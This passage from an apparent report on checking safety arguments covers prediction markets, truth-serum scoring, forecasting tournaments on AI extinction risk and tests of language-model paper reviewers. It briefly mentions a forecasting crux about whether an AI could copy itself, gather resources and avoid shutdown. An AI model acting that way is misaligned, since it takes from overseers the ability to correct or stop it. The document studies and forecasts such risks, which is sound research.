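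Finally, people may argue less well for an objection they don't hold. In experiments published in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a sincere dissenter stimulated more original thinking in a group than someone playing devil's advocate. In 2002, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that genuine disagreement was also better at stopping groups from seeking only information that supported their first choice, although a devil's advocate helped a little.

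These experiments measured how dissent affects a group's discussion, not how many errors the dissenter finds. The gap in the MIRI proof was real whatever the reviewer thought of the paper. Sincerity probably matters more for contested premises, where there is no proof to check and a half-hearted critic may stop at the first reasonable answer. The sponsor can hire people who already disagree to review those premises, as Open Philanthropy did when it sent Carlsmith's report to both Soares and Thorstad.

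## Prediction markets and forecasting panels

Open Philanthropy asked Kokotajlo and Thorstad to put a probability on the same argument. They answered 65% and 0.00002%, and neither stood to lose money by being wrong. In a prediction market, people bet on their opinions. Anyone can trade, so the sponsor of an argument can't choose its critics, and the price gives a running estimate of a claim's probability.

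### How a price becomes a probability

*Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson, 1990) explains the mechanism with a bet on rain. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One is worth $10 if it rains on Monday and the other is worth $10 if it doesn't, so the bank takes no risk. A buyer can keep one coupon and sell the other. If rain coupons trade at $3.20, the market's estimate of the chance of rain is 32%. Somebody who thinks the chance is 50% expects to make $1.80 on each rain coupon, and pushes the price up by buying them.

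An obscure argument may attract few traders, but a sponsor can pay for an automated trader that always quotes a price. Hanson later devised a popular formula for one. If it has sold c₁ "yes" shares and c₀ "no" shares, and each winning share pays $1, its price in dollars for the next "yes" share is

$$p=\frac{e^{c_1/b}}{e^{c_1/b}+e^{c_0/b}}$$

where the sponsor chooses b. With b = 100, the price starts at 50 cents, and a trader who buys 100 "yes" shares pays about $62 in total and moves it to 73 cents. The sponsor can't lose more than b ln 2, or about $69. This is cheap, but nobody will spend a week checking a proof in order to win a share of $69.

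Prediction markets depend on someone eventually settling the question. If nobody ever rules on whether it rained, a coupon that pays out for rain is worth only what the next buyer will pay for it.

### Hanson's answer to slow and vague questions

Hanson proposed in 1990 that scientists bet on their disputes, and published a journal version of the proposal, *Could gambling save science?*, in 1995. His main example is Alfred Wegener, who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an outcast in 1930, three decades before geologists took it seriously. In a betting market, Wegener could have staked a small sum at odds that gave his theory a 20% chance. His opponents would have had to accept that figure or risk money to push it down. A body of geologists might have made the final ruling a century later.

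Traders need not wait that long to profit. Hanson points out that fifty-year-olds buy forty-year bonds because they can sell them at any time, and Wegener's supporters could have sold their bets at a profit once the evidence turned in his favor. But he concedes that long-term questions attract less research, since less news arrives each year, and that a trader who is right may wait decades for others to agree.

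For vague questions, he suggests adding "too vague to judge" as an answer and letting judges split the payout between answers. The judges' fee comes out of the stakes, which gives traders a reason to sell before the ruling. If the stakes are too small to cover the fee, the market gambles them for a chance at a sum that is large enough. Suppose traders have staked $10, and the judges charge $5 but may take at most 10% of the stakes. The market bets the $10 on a one in five chance of $50. If it wins, the judges get their $5, and if it loses, every coupon is worthless and nobody needs a ruling.

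This makes judging affordable, but it doesn't help the judges find the right answer. For that, Hanson relies on opinions converging as evidence accumulates, which he expects for most questions of fact. A price can be useful long before opinions converge, provided traders expect the eventual ruling to be correct.

### Betting on replications

The best tests of the idea come from attempts to repeat published experiments. Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015) traces these tests to a conversation in a bar. Anna Dreber was wondering how good her instincts were about a psychology study she thought was "cute, but unlikely to be true", and Thomas Pfeiffer told her about Hanson's paper. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran markets alongside a large project to replicate psychology studies. Researchers had two weeks to trade with $100 each, and a share paid $1 if the replication found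 a statistically significant effect in the original direction.

Colin Camerer and colleagues did the same in two further projects, which *Probabilistic forecasting of replication studies* describes. One repeated 18 economics experiments and the other 21 social science studies from *Nature* and *Science*. A fourth market covered another set of psychology studies. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction that the study will replicate, the results are:

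| Studies | Number | Replicated | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (2015) | 41 | 16 | 29 (71%) |
| Economics (2016) | 18 | 11 | 11 (61%) |
| *Nature* and *Science* (2018) | 21 | 13 | 18 (86%) |
| Psychology (2019) | 24 | 11 | 18 (75%) |
| **All** | **104** | **51** | **76 (73%)** |

About half of the studies replicated, and a coin toss would have been right about half the time. The economics market was less useful than its 61% suggests, because every price was above 50 cents. It predicted that every study would replicate, and so missed all seven failures. Surveys of researchers did nearly as well as the markets overall. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* puts the surveys' accuracy at 66%. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) pooled the data in *Predicting replicability* and concluded that researchers know something about which findings will hold up, and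 that both markets and surveys can draw out that knowledge.

AI traders have not clearly improved on this. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) compares markets of humans, of AIs and of both together. The human market did best in at least two events, with up to 40 human traders each, and came last in another. Its average error in the two events where it did best was 0.414 and 0.378. Answering 50% every time would give an error of 0.5.

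Replication is unusually well suited to a market because the organisers agree on a test in advance and somebody carries it out. *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* notes that a hypothesis is harder to bet on than an experiment, because no single event proves it and scientists reach a consensus gradually. Traders in replication markets also had a good idea of the signs of a weak study, such as a surprising effect in a small sample. Nobody has a comparable record of which arguments about human extinction turned out to be wrong.

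### A market on human extinction

A prediction market could sell a "yes" share that pays $1 if humanity is extinct by 2100 and a "no" share that pays $1 if it isn't. For simplicity, assume the stakes earn interest, so there is no cost to waiting. Alice thinks the risk is 20%, so, as with the rain coupons, a "yes" share should be worth 20 cents to her. But it would pay only if she and everyone who might inherit the money were dead.

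A "no" share pays $1 in every future in which anybody can spend it. In the other futures it is worthless, but so is cash. Alice should therefore prefer a "no" share to 95 cents in cash, and so should everyone else, whether they put the risk at 0.1% or 90%. Their trades will drive the price of "yes" close to zero whatever they believe. A few people might buy "yes" shares to resell during the next panic, but then the price would depend on their guesses about how easily other traders panic. Hanson noted this problem in 1990, writing that few people would probably bet on nuclear war destroying most of civilisation.

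One way around this is to pay the pessimist first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation. Some people would accept those terms just because they wanted the money now, so the interest rate is a poor guide to the borrower's beliefs about AI.

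### Betting on what people will say

Traders can't collect on a bet that the catastrophe will happen, so a market could instead pay out on an expert panel's later verdict about the argument. Such markets are feasible. In *Using prediction markets to forecast research evaluations*, Munafo, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) ran one on how assessors would grade 33 British chemistry departments. But traders would profit from predicting the panel's verdict even if it was wrong.

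For example, a trader who has worked through a safety argument thinks there is a 90% chance that it has a fatal flaw. She expects the panel to pass it if it is sound, and to miss the flaw 70% of the time if there is one. The chance of a pass is then

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.7=0.73$$

If shares in "pass" and "fail" each cost 50 cents, she can expect to make 23 cents on each "pass" share and lose 23 cents on each "fail" share, even though she is nearly sure that the argument is bad. Trades like hers would push the price of "pass" towards 73 cents, and a reader might find that reassuring.

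She can do better if she can explain the flaw. She buys "fail" at 50 cents and publishes her explanation. If the panel is now certain to notice any flaw, the chance of failure rises to 90%, and she can sell for a profit of 40 cents a share. The market has then paid her for criticism, but it pays only for flaws that the panel will accept. Pasinetti could have profited from his counterexample to Levhari's theorem, but Schwarz could not have counted on a panel of philosophers to share his view of functional decision theory.

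The panel whose judgment settles a forecasting question can be a single person. In a Forecasting Research Institute tournament, one question asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that specialists gave this a 9% chance and generalists 1%. Some forecasters may have considered what Bostrom would be willing to say as much as how AI would progress.

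Traders could also bet on whether an argument's author will concede. The nearest evidence comes from markets on personal goals. On Manifold, where users trade play money, people open markets on whether they will finish a draft by Friday or go to the gym three times this week. They control the outcome, usually report it and may trade on it themselves. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) finds that traders overestimate how often these people succeed. An author who owned "no" shares would gain by refusing to concede. The outcome might also have little to do with the argument. Lisi kept working on E8 after Distler and Garibaldi's theorem, so a market on whether he would give up would have resolved "no" however good the theorem was.

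Manifold has also had markets on which posts will finish near the top of LessWrong's yearly review. These resolve on time and with little dispute, but they predict which posts voters will like, and the voters can trade in the markets.

### Prelec's truth serum

In 2004 the psychologist Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each expert answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An expert's score for the answer is

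$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share who gave that answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right)$$

where the average is a geometric mean. The expert earns a separate score for making accurate predictions.

Suppose 40% of experts say a proof has a gap, but on average the experts predicted that 20% would say so. Those who reported a gap receive a score of ln(0.4/0.2), or 0.69. The 60% who called the proof sound receive ln(0.6/0.8), or −0.29, because their answer was less common than the experts predicted.

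The method works because people who have noticed a gap take this as a sign that others have noticed it too. They therefore expect "gap" to be a more common answer than the rest of the group expects, so they think it will score best. Prelec proved that honesty gives each person the best expected score if the others are honest, the group is large and its members share the same prior beliefs.

Bayesian truth serum could help a minority who see a problem but would rather not say so in front of famous colleagues. But it elicits only what people already think. If no expert has noticed a hidden premise, all of them will honestly call the argument sound. An answer that is more common than people predicted can also be wrong, and a faction could produce one by agreeing on it in advance. The method also assumes shared priors, which is a poor fit for AI risk because people who disagree about it often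 start from very different expectations.

### Markets that settle themselves

The truth serum collects opinions without combining them into one forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, describe a market that does both:

1. People make forecasts one at a time, and each sees all the earlier ones.
2. After every forecast, the market closes with some small, fixed probability.
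3. The final forecast stands in for the truth. The last few people get a flat fee, and everybody else's payment depends on whether they moved the forecast towards the final one.

If the previous forecast was p, a person changes it to q and the final forecast is r, the payment is

$$r\ln\frac{q}{p}+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Somebody who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if it finishes at 80% and loses 0.26 if it finishes at 30%.

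The final forecast is a reasonable stand-in for the truth because the person making it has seen everyone else's forecasts. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that forecasters do best by being honest if the others are honest. The proof assumes that forecasters share a prior, reason perfectly and have private clues that are independent of one another given the truth.

Readers of a safety argument seldom have independent clues. They have mostly read the same papers and may have accepted the same hidden premise. Imagine a critic who is 90% sure that an argument is flawed but expects later forecasters to settle on 20%. The current forecast is 50%. These are her payments if she is right about the others:

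| Her forecast that the argument is flawed | Payment |
|---|---|
| 90%, her real opinion | −1.17 |
| 20%, her guess about the others | +0.19 |

This couldn't happen in the mathematical model, because later forecasters would take her 90% as evidence and move towards it, but real forecasters might decide she was a crank.

The proof also allows less helpful equilibria, such as everyone repeating the same number. Srinivasan and colleagues consider these less plausible, and under their rules repetition earns nothing.

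Traders can also manipulate the market. In a simpler market that pays out at its closing price, a rich trader could push the price up just before the close and so raise the payout. A random closing time makes this harder because nobody knows who will trade last, although someone with twenty accounts would have twenty chances of being last. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) describes the random close as a clever trick but raises concerns about the assumption that each person takes part exactly once, and about how to run the scheme without controlling who joins.

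Evidence on whether such markets work is thin. Ahlstrom-Vij's *Self-resolving Information Markets* compared them with ordinary markets in an experiment, and the results support the idea that traders bet as if the truth would settle the question. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) is more sceptical and calls these markets a bubble with no fundamental value. The 2019 replication market in the table above paid out on its final prices because the experiments took too long. But its traders had expected an ordinary market, so its 75% accuracy doesn't show that a self-resolving one would do as well.

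A related method, reciprocal scoring, has done better. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) compared forecasters paid for predicting other forecasters' answers with forecasters paid for predicting what actually happened, and found the two groups equally accurate. A possible reason, given in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, is that if all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on. However, researchers can confirm the method's accuracy only on questions that are eventually answered, and forecasters have usually had practice in getting such questions right.

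*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes adding a chat to a play-money market. When trading ends, a random draw picks the winning side, and each side's chance of winning equals its final price. The paper argues that experts would then share what they know in the chat and trade as if the truth would decide the outcome. This argument is not fully formal, but the chat would leave a record of objections that people could check, even if the prices were inaccurate.

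### Four months of argument about extinction

Forecasting panels record their members' reasons as well as their probabilities, so researchers can see whether arguing changes members' minds. Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They included specialists in dangers such as AI or pandemics, and "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. The median specialist on AI put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

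Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, even though the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. The researchers suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when there is little risk of an embarrassing result. In support of this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

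Perhaps people had not engaged properly with the other side, so the institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023. It was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI spent eight weeks on background reading, written debate and video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project in detail.

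Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, which reduced the ratio between them from 250 to about 170. Some of that reduction had nothing to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

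Participants also looked for *cruxes*, short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. They forecast the answers to 33 of these, mostly due to resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. Near-term economic effects of AI, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes.

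Arithmetic limits how far forecasters can expect any crux to change their estimates. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can see at most a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* adds that if one question could be expected to close most of the gap between the two sides, they would already disagree less.

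The two groups were much closer about the very long run. For a broader set of disasters over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or well-being, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40% and the sceptics 30%. Both groups thought it very likely that powerful AI would arrive by 2100. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans in 2045 as the main force shaping the future, while the sceptics expected this in 2450.

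Sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted real demonstrations. Their objection is a reason to doubt every such argument, but it doesn't identify a mistake in any of them. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Relying on peers in this way makes sense if they would have learned something new, but it could also keep the whole group wrong.

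Adversarial collaborations rarely end with one side adopting the other's view. In a 2025 survey of researchers who had taken part in them, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated.

By 2025 the organisers of the 2022 tournament could score 38 of its 172 questions. The superforecasters and the specialists had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025 an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and specialists 8.6%. Across four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

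Across all 38 questions, the specialists and the other group were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. The results therefore give little reason to favor the specialists' estimates of extinction risk. Individual forecasters also did no better than a simple rule predicting no change. Many more questions resolve in 2030, and they may be more informative.

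### What a price leaves out

If a good market existed for a safety argument and priced it at 50%, readers would learn that well-informed people doubted the argument, but the author would not learn what to fix. An argument with three premises has a 50% chance of being sound if one premise has a 50% chance of being true and the others are certain, or if each independently has about a 79% chance of being true. Critics should concentrate on the uncertain premise in the first case and examine all three in the second.

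Hanson's coupons can be split further to let traders bet on one premise given that another is true, much as Carlsmith's report asked reviewers for a probability at each stage. But the market then has to resolve each premise separately, and traders would know how to price only the premises that somebody can test. Debates can show where people disagree without a market. *Why They Disagree*, for example, sorts disagreements about AI risk on one popular podcast into premises about definitions, facts, causes and morals.

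Market prices can help reviewers decide which arguments to check first. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, 162 social scientists traded on whether 41 experiments would replicate, knowing that researchers would repeat the twelve with the highest prices, the twelve with the lowest and two picked at random. Ten of the top twelve replicated, compared with four of the bottom twelve. A company with many safety arguments and one red team might use a similar market to rank the arguments. It would still need a way to settle the bets, perhaps the red team's verdict, and the red team would have to find the faulty step itself.

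## Review by language models and proof checkers

A red team can take weeks to find a faulty step. A language model can search the same argument in minutes, and the best one in Litvak's planted-error test cost about 30 cents per paper. A model reads the argument as ordinary text and lists suspected faults, some of which may not be faults. A *proof checker* is a program that verifies that the conclusion follows from the premises by permitted steps, after somebody has translated the argument into a formal language.

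### What a proof checker certifies

In Lean, a popular proof checker, the user writes out the definitions, the premises, the conclusion and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed rules of logic and rejects the proof if any step fails. Unless the kernel has a bug, an accepted proof contains no wrong steps, whoever or whatever wrote it. This is especially useful for AI-written mathematics. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues report in *TheoPhysEval* (2026) that AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and the "dying percolation conjecture" in 2026, and formal proofs accompany both solutions.

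Lean would have rejected any proof of Levhari's theorem about switching techniques, because the theorem was false, and he would probably have found the bad step while trying to formalise it. Lean would also have rejected a proof that every agent must either maximise expected utility or accept sure losses, until somebody added completeness as a premise. Formalising an argument can therefore expose a hidden premise if the derivation needs it. But Lean would have accepted von Neumann's proof, because additivity was one of its stated premises and a proof checker doesn't test whether stated premises are true.

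A person also has to check that the formal statement means what readers think it means. For example, Lean defines any number divided by zero as zero. Suppose a company formalises "this system fails less than once in a billion hours" as failures divided by hours of operation being less than 10⁻⁹. Lean would then accept a proof of this statement for a system that has never run.

Few safety arguments are proofs. Somebody could formalise Carlsmith's six-premise argument about AI, but the proof checker Lean could check only that his probabilities multiply to about 5%.

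### How Google's Paper Assistant Tool works

Language models can read arguments that nobody has formalised. The simplest method is to give a model the whole paper and ask for mistakes, but checking a long proof can take more text than the model can handle at once. Repeated runs can also produce many issues to check and still miss the critical error. If each run reports ten issues and has a 10% chance of finding that error, ten independent runs produce about 100 issues and only a 65% chance that the error is among them.

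Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, describe a system designed to avoid both problems. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) uses Google's Gemini models and specialises in mathematics and computer science. It works in four stages:

1. **Segmenting.** One agent divides the paper into segments, each a set of pages on one theme, such as the theory or the experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages needn't be consecutive.
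2. **Allocating compute.** The same agent gives each segment a budget of computing power, with more for dense or difficult material.
3. **Deep review.** Other agents check one segment each, with the whole paper available for reference.
4. **Synthesis.** A final agent merges the reports, removes duplicates and uses Google search to look for papers or theorems that the reviewing agents have invented.

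### Twenty-nine errors that authors admitted

Jayaram and colleagues tested PAT on part of SPOT, a collection of 83 papers with 91 errors, all acknowledged by the papers' authors in a correction or retraction (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*). The test covered the 26 mathematics and computer science papers with faulty equations or proofs, which contained 29 errors. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%), and PAT, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while PAT built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

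Jayaram and colleagues list these results next to 21.1%, the best score in the original SPOT paper, but warn that the figures are not directly comparable. Their grader accepted any logically equivalent description of an error, whereas they say the original grader required exact keyword matches. The two scores also cover different errors. OpenAI's o3 model found 21.1% of all 91 errors, which included 27 duplicated images, none of which it found. On equations and proofs, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in at least one of four runs. The fair comparison is between PAT and the single call, which differ by ten errors.

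PAT may also have had help from the withdrawal notices, which are public and which its last stage could have found when it searched the web. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, switched off web search in a similar test for this reason, but Jayaram and colleagues do not report doing so. They also do not count PAT's false alarms.

### What authors made of it

Google also offered PAT to authors before they submitted papers to the 2026 conferences STOC (theoretical computer science) and ICML (machine learning). An earlier version of the tool reviewed over 4,700 submissions.

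| Authors who said that PAT... | STOC (124 replies) | ICML (733 replies) |
|---|---|---|
| was something they would use again | 97% | 92.1% |
| was very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| gave feedback that was mostly or entirely grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| found theoretical errors that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

The replies cover at most about 18% of the submissions, and satisfied authors may have been more likely to reply. Still, many authors liked the tool even though a large minority did not find its feedback mostly grounded. Authors know their own proofs and can often dismiss a false alarm quickly, but someone who only relies on the argument would take much longer.

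It was also easy for authors to act on the reports, because they could correct a paper before anyone else saw the mistake. One author described "an embarrassingly simple bug that evaded us for months", which took seven or eight pages of new technical content to fix. But readers never see the report, so they can't tell which parts of the argument PAT flagged or whether the authors responded.

### Planted errors and real ones

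Researchers have run several larger tests with planted errors. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) altered papers in eight fields, including econometrics and mathematics. Their best system caught 71.6% of the errors. It caught 85.2% of flaws in experiments but only 47.3% of small changes to formulas. Six different models together caught 83.3% of all the errors. But when Litvak ran the same model three times, the extra runs found nothing new. A sponsor who can afford several checks should probably use different models rather than rerun one.

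The instructions given to a model also affect how many errors it catches. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. When they gave the coding agent Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it caught 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With detailed instructions on what to check, the same agent with the same tools caught 61.0%, partly because it now wrote programs to test the numbers.

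The largest survey of errors that nobody planted is the late-2025 search of 2,500 machine-learning papers by Bianchi and colleagues. One call to GPT-5 looked for mistakes and a second discarded likely false alarms. On average, 4.66 flagged mistakes per paper remained, over half of them in formulas or derivations. Since people confirmed 83.2% of a sample, and the checker found 60% of planted errors, a rough estimate of the true number is

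$$\frac{4.66\times0.832}{0.60}\approx6.5$$

per paper. Most were minor. In one of the more serious cases, a proof about neural networks assumed that two graphs with the same combined output must have the same end nodes, although only the values at those nodes had to match. The average for the conference NeurIPS rose from 3.8 flagged mistakes in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

In October 2026, Teo and colleagues reported testing four review systems on papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv. The papers came from WithdrarXiv, the collection that also supplied some of SPOT's errors. The team's own system had caught over 70% of planted contradictions of a paper's main claims, but it identified the admitted error in only 16.1% of the withdrawn papers, or 26.1% if a similar complaint counted. The other systems did worse on the withdrawn papers.

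Part of this gap comes from vague withdrawal notices. One notice gave the reason as "a flaw in Lemma 9", and a review that said the lemma's correctness was not convincingly established got no credit under the stricter grading. The systems also used older models, wrote general reviews instead of looking for errors, and were designed for machine-learning papers, while most of the withdrawn papers were in mathematics or physics. PAT's 89.7% therefore doesn't contradict these results, but readers can conclude very little from "an AI checked it" unless they know the model, the instructions and the kind of argument.

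### Doing the calculation again

A model can also expose a mistake without reading the faulty solution. For TheoPhysEval, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, which would typically take a world expert about a day or less each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each. The organisers had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when the specialists rechecked, they found subtle errors in their own solutions and the model's answers were correct.

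Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists examined 152 questions from three collections that a model had apparently failed on every attempt, and attributed only four of the failures to the model. The rest came from wrong reference solutions, defective questions or bad grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is equal to it. In another collection, written by experts, the physicists repaired 29 of 50 questions.

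Some of the defective questions omitted an assumption that the answer depended on, such as a boundary condition. These assumptions were in effect hidden premises, and they were discovered because a solver who did not share them got a different result. A promising way to look for hidden premises in a safety argument is therefore to give a model the stated premises, ask it to derive the risk, and investigate any disagreement.

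The method can't reveal a mistake that the model also makes, and experts have little reason to recheck an answer that matches their own. It also misses errors that don't change the answer. A recalculation would have reproduced the RHIC committee's upper limit of one in 10,000, but the committee's mistake was to call that limit comfortable.

### How many reports are false

Zubeldia and colleagues also ran their review systems on unaltered papers, and for most systems they judged under 10% of the reported errors to be clearly false. Reports of mathematical errors were much less reliable. Across the leading models, 30% of those in astrophysics and 67% of those in machine learning were false. These rates are high for anyone who hopes to check a proof with a model, but software made the judgements. Bianchi and colleagues found far fewer false alarms when people did the checking, though their second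 call to GPT-5 had already removed some false alarms before people checked.

Counting false alarms is hard because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real paper. In the original SPOT test, 6.1% of o3's reports matched a known error, and Son and colleagues counted all the others as false. If published papers contain as many small mistakes as Bianchi and colleagues estimate, some of the rest were probably correct.

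Authors can also mistake correct criticism for a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues let the public use one of their systems and examined the 283 of its comments that users voted down. About 39% were false alarms, but 22% were correct points that the author had dismissed, much as Einstein dismissed Robertson's report.

### Errors that the tests leave out

Almost all of these tests measure whether a system finds calculation errors, contradictions and misreported facts, because researchers can plant such errors and agree on whether the system found them. Zubeldia and colleagues explicitly exclude missing controls and questions of interpretation. A model of catastrophic risk that leaves out an important mechanism may contain no false sentence, so a high score on these benchmarks is weak evidence that a language model would notice the omission.

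The nearest evidence comes from one of the papers that Litvak altered, in which he deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would wonder whether they had reported only the favorable results, but none of the AI systems raised this concern. Nguyen and colleagues also compared AI comments with those of human referees, who wrote 39% of all the comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as its scope or motivation.

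These gaps make a clean report much less reassuring. In Ord and colleagues' example, the total risk is about one in a million, and a clean report from a tool that finds 90% of all flaws cuts it to about one in ten million. But suppose half of the possible flaws are model errors and hidden premises that the tool never finds, and it finds 90% of the rest. A clean report then cuts the risk only to about one in 1.8 million.

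A clean report is even weaker evidence if the authors have revised the argument until the same tool found no more problems. Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge that authors who use AI tools may remove obvious problems and make a weak paper look stronger than it is.

Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, announced that the American Economic Association's journals would run Refine, a commercial AI tool, on papers they were seriously considering. The journals will use it only to find technical mistakes, and authors can ignore suggestions they don't find useful. In Litvak's test on psychology papers, Refine was among the best systems at finding statistical errors and among the weakest on causal inference.

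### Philosophical arguments and AI-written text

Arguments about AI risk often depend on concepts such as "power-seeking", which have no agreed definition. Philosophers test definitions by looking for counterexamples, and *The Counterexample Game* (2026) set language models the same task. Five human experts judged many of the models' counterexamples invalid, including many from Claude Opus 4.5, the best model tested. When the models tried to repair definitions over several rounds, the definitions became longer and less natural, and the revisions became repetitive. Newer models may do better.

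Models can also overrate a criticism. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes a failure in which a model called a critique "excellent" for exposing a hidden "ought" in a premise. It is easy to accuse an argument of hiding a premise, and a model that rates such accusations highly without checking them will produce false alarms that computer algebra cannot remove. The same work suggests that more capable models could judge worse in some respects, for instance if developers train them harder to please users.

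There is some evidence that language models are also biased towards AI-written text. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that language models tended to rate their own summaries above those written by other models or by people. For this reason, Zubeldia and colleagues used judges from three different companies. A company that drafts a safety argument with its own model should have a different model check it. It isn't clear, though, whether this bias makes a model miss more errors, since the planted-error tests did not compare AI-written arguments with human ones.

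### Tools for the Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal plans to use language models mainly where people can easily check their output. Its first priority is a tool that checks new submissions for problems before the editor sends them to referees. The tool would report only mistakes that an editor could confirm from a paragraph or two of the paper. If it proves accurate, the journal may return flagged papers to their authors automatically, with an explanation. Authors could resubmit after considering the criticism and fixing any real problems.

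The journal may also buy AI reports from services such as Refine, at around $30 or more each. Referees would see them only after submitting their own first reports, so that the AI's list of problems doesn't determine what they look for. This seems wise for conceptual papers, where a referee who starts from a list of small mistakes might never examine the premises. The journal also wants to try giving referees private AI feedback on their draft reports, and is following proposals for an AI to arbitrate factual disputes between referees and authors.

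The journal expects few submissions at first, so its editors can check the tools' output by hand. If they publish the results, others can see how often these tools raise false alarms about alignment research.

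## Whether many open critics find more errors than a few referees

Someone who wants a safety argument checked can ask two or three chosen experts or let anyone comment. Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025), in *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, make the best-developed case for letting anyone comment. They want authors to post papers on a site like arXiv, where anyone could publish a review and a score. They claim this would sort good papers from bad more reliably than journals do.

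### The jury theorem

Their argument starts from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group votes on a question that has a right answer, each member has a better than even chance of being right, and the members' mistakes are independent. Then a larger group is more likely to have a correct majority. If each reviewer is right with probability 0.6, the chance that at least two out of three are right is

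$$0.6^3+3\times0.6^2\times0.4=0.648$$

or about 65%. With five reviewers it is 68%, and with 101 it is about 98%.

To apply this to papers, Arvan and colleagues need four premises:

1. Competent readers would roughly agree on what makes a given paper good.
2. Reviewers are better than chance at recognising it.
3. They judge independently enough.
4. Open review brings more reviewers to each paper.

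They argue that anyone who trusts journals already accepts the first two assumptions, since readers would learn nothing from a journal's approval if reviewers were no better than chance or had no common standard. They also prove a version of the result for numerical scores. If the scores are independent and each has variance σ², the average of n scores has variance σ²/n, so quadrupling the number of reviewers halves the typical error.

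The premise about competence requires more than being right about most papers. If 90% of papers are sound, a reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time, but a thousand such reviewers will approve every flawed paper. A bigger vote catches flawed papers only if each reviewer has a better than even chance of rejecting *those* papers. Reviewers seem unlikely to do that well on subtle flaws, given that the *BMJ*'s referees missed at least two thirds of planted errors.

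### One critic can be enough

Finding an error is different from voting on quality. Suppose an argument has one serious flaw, and each of 101 critics has a 5% chance of noticing it. On average, about five will notice it and the other 96 will think the argument is sound, so a majority vote would almost always pass it. But if one of the five explains the flaw and the other critics recognise it, the group has found the error.

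Each critic misses the flaw with probability 1 − p. If there are n critics and they work independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

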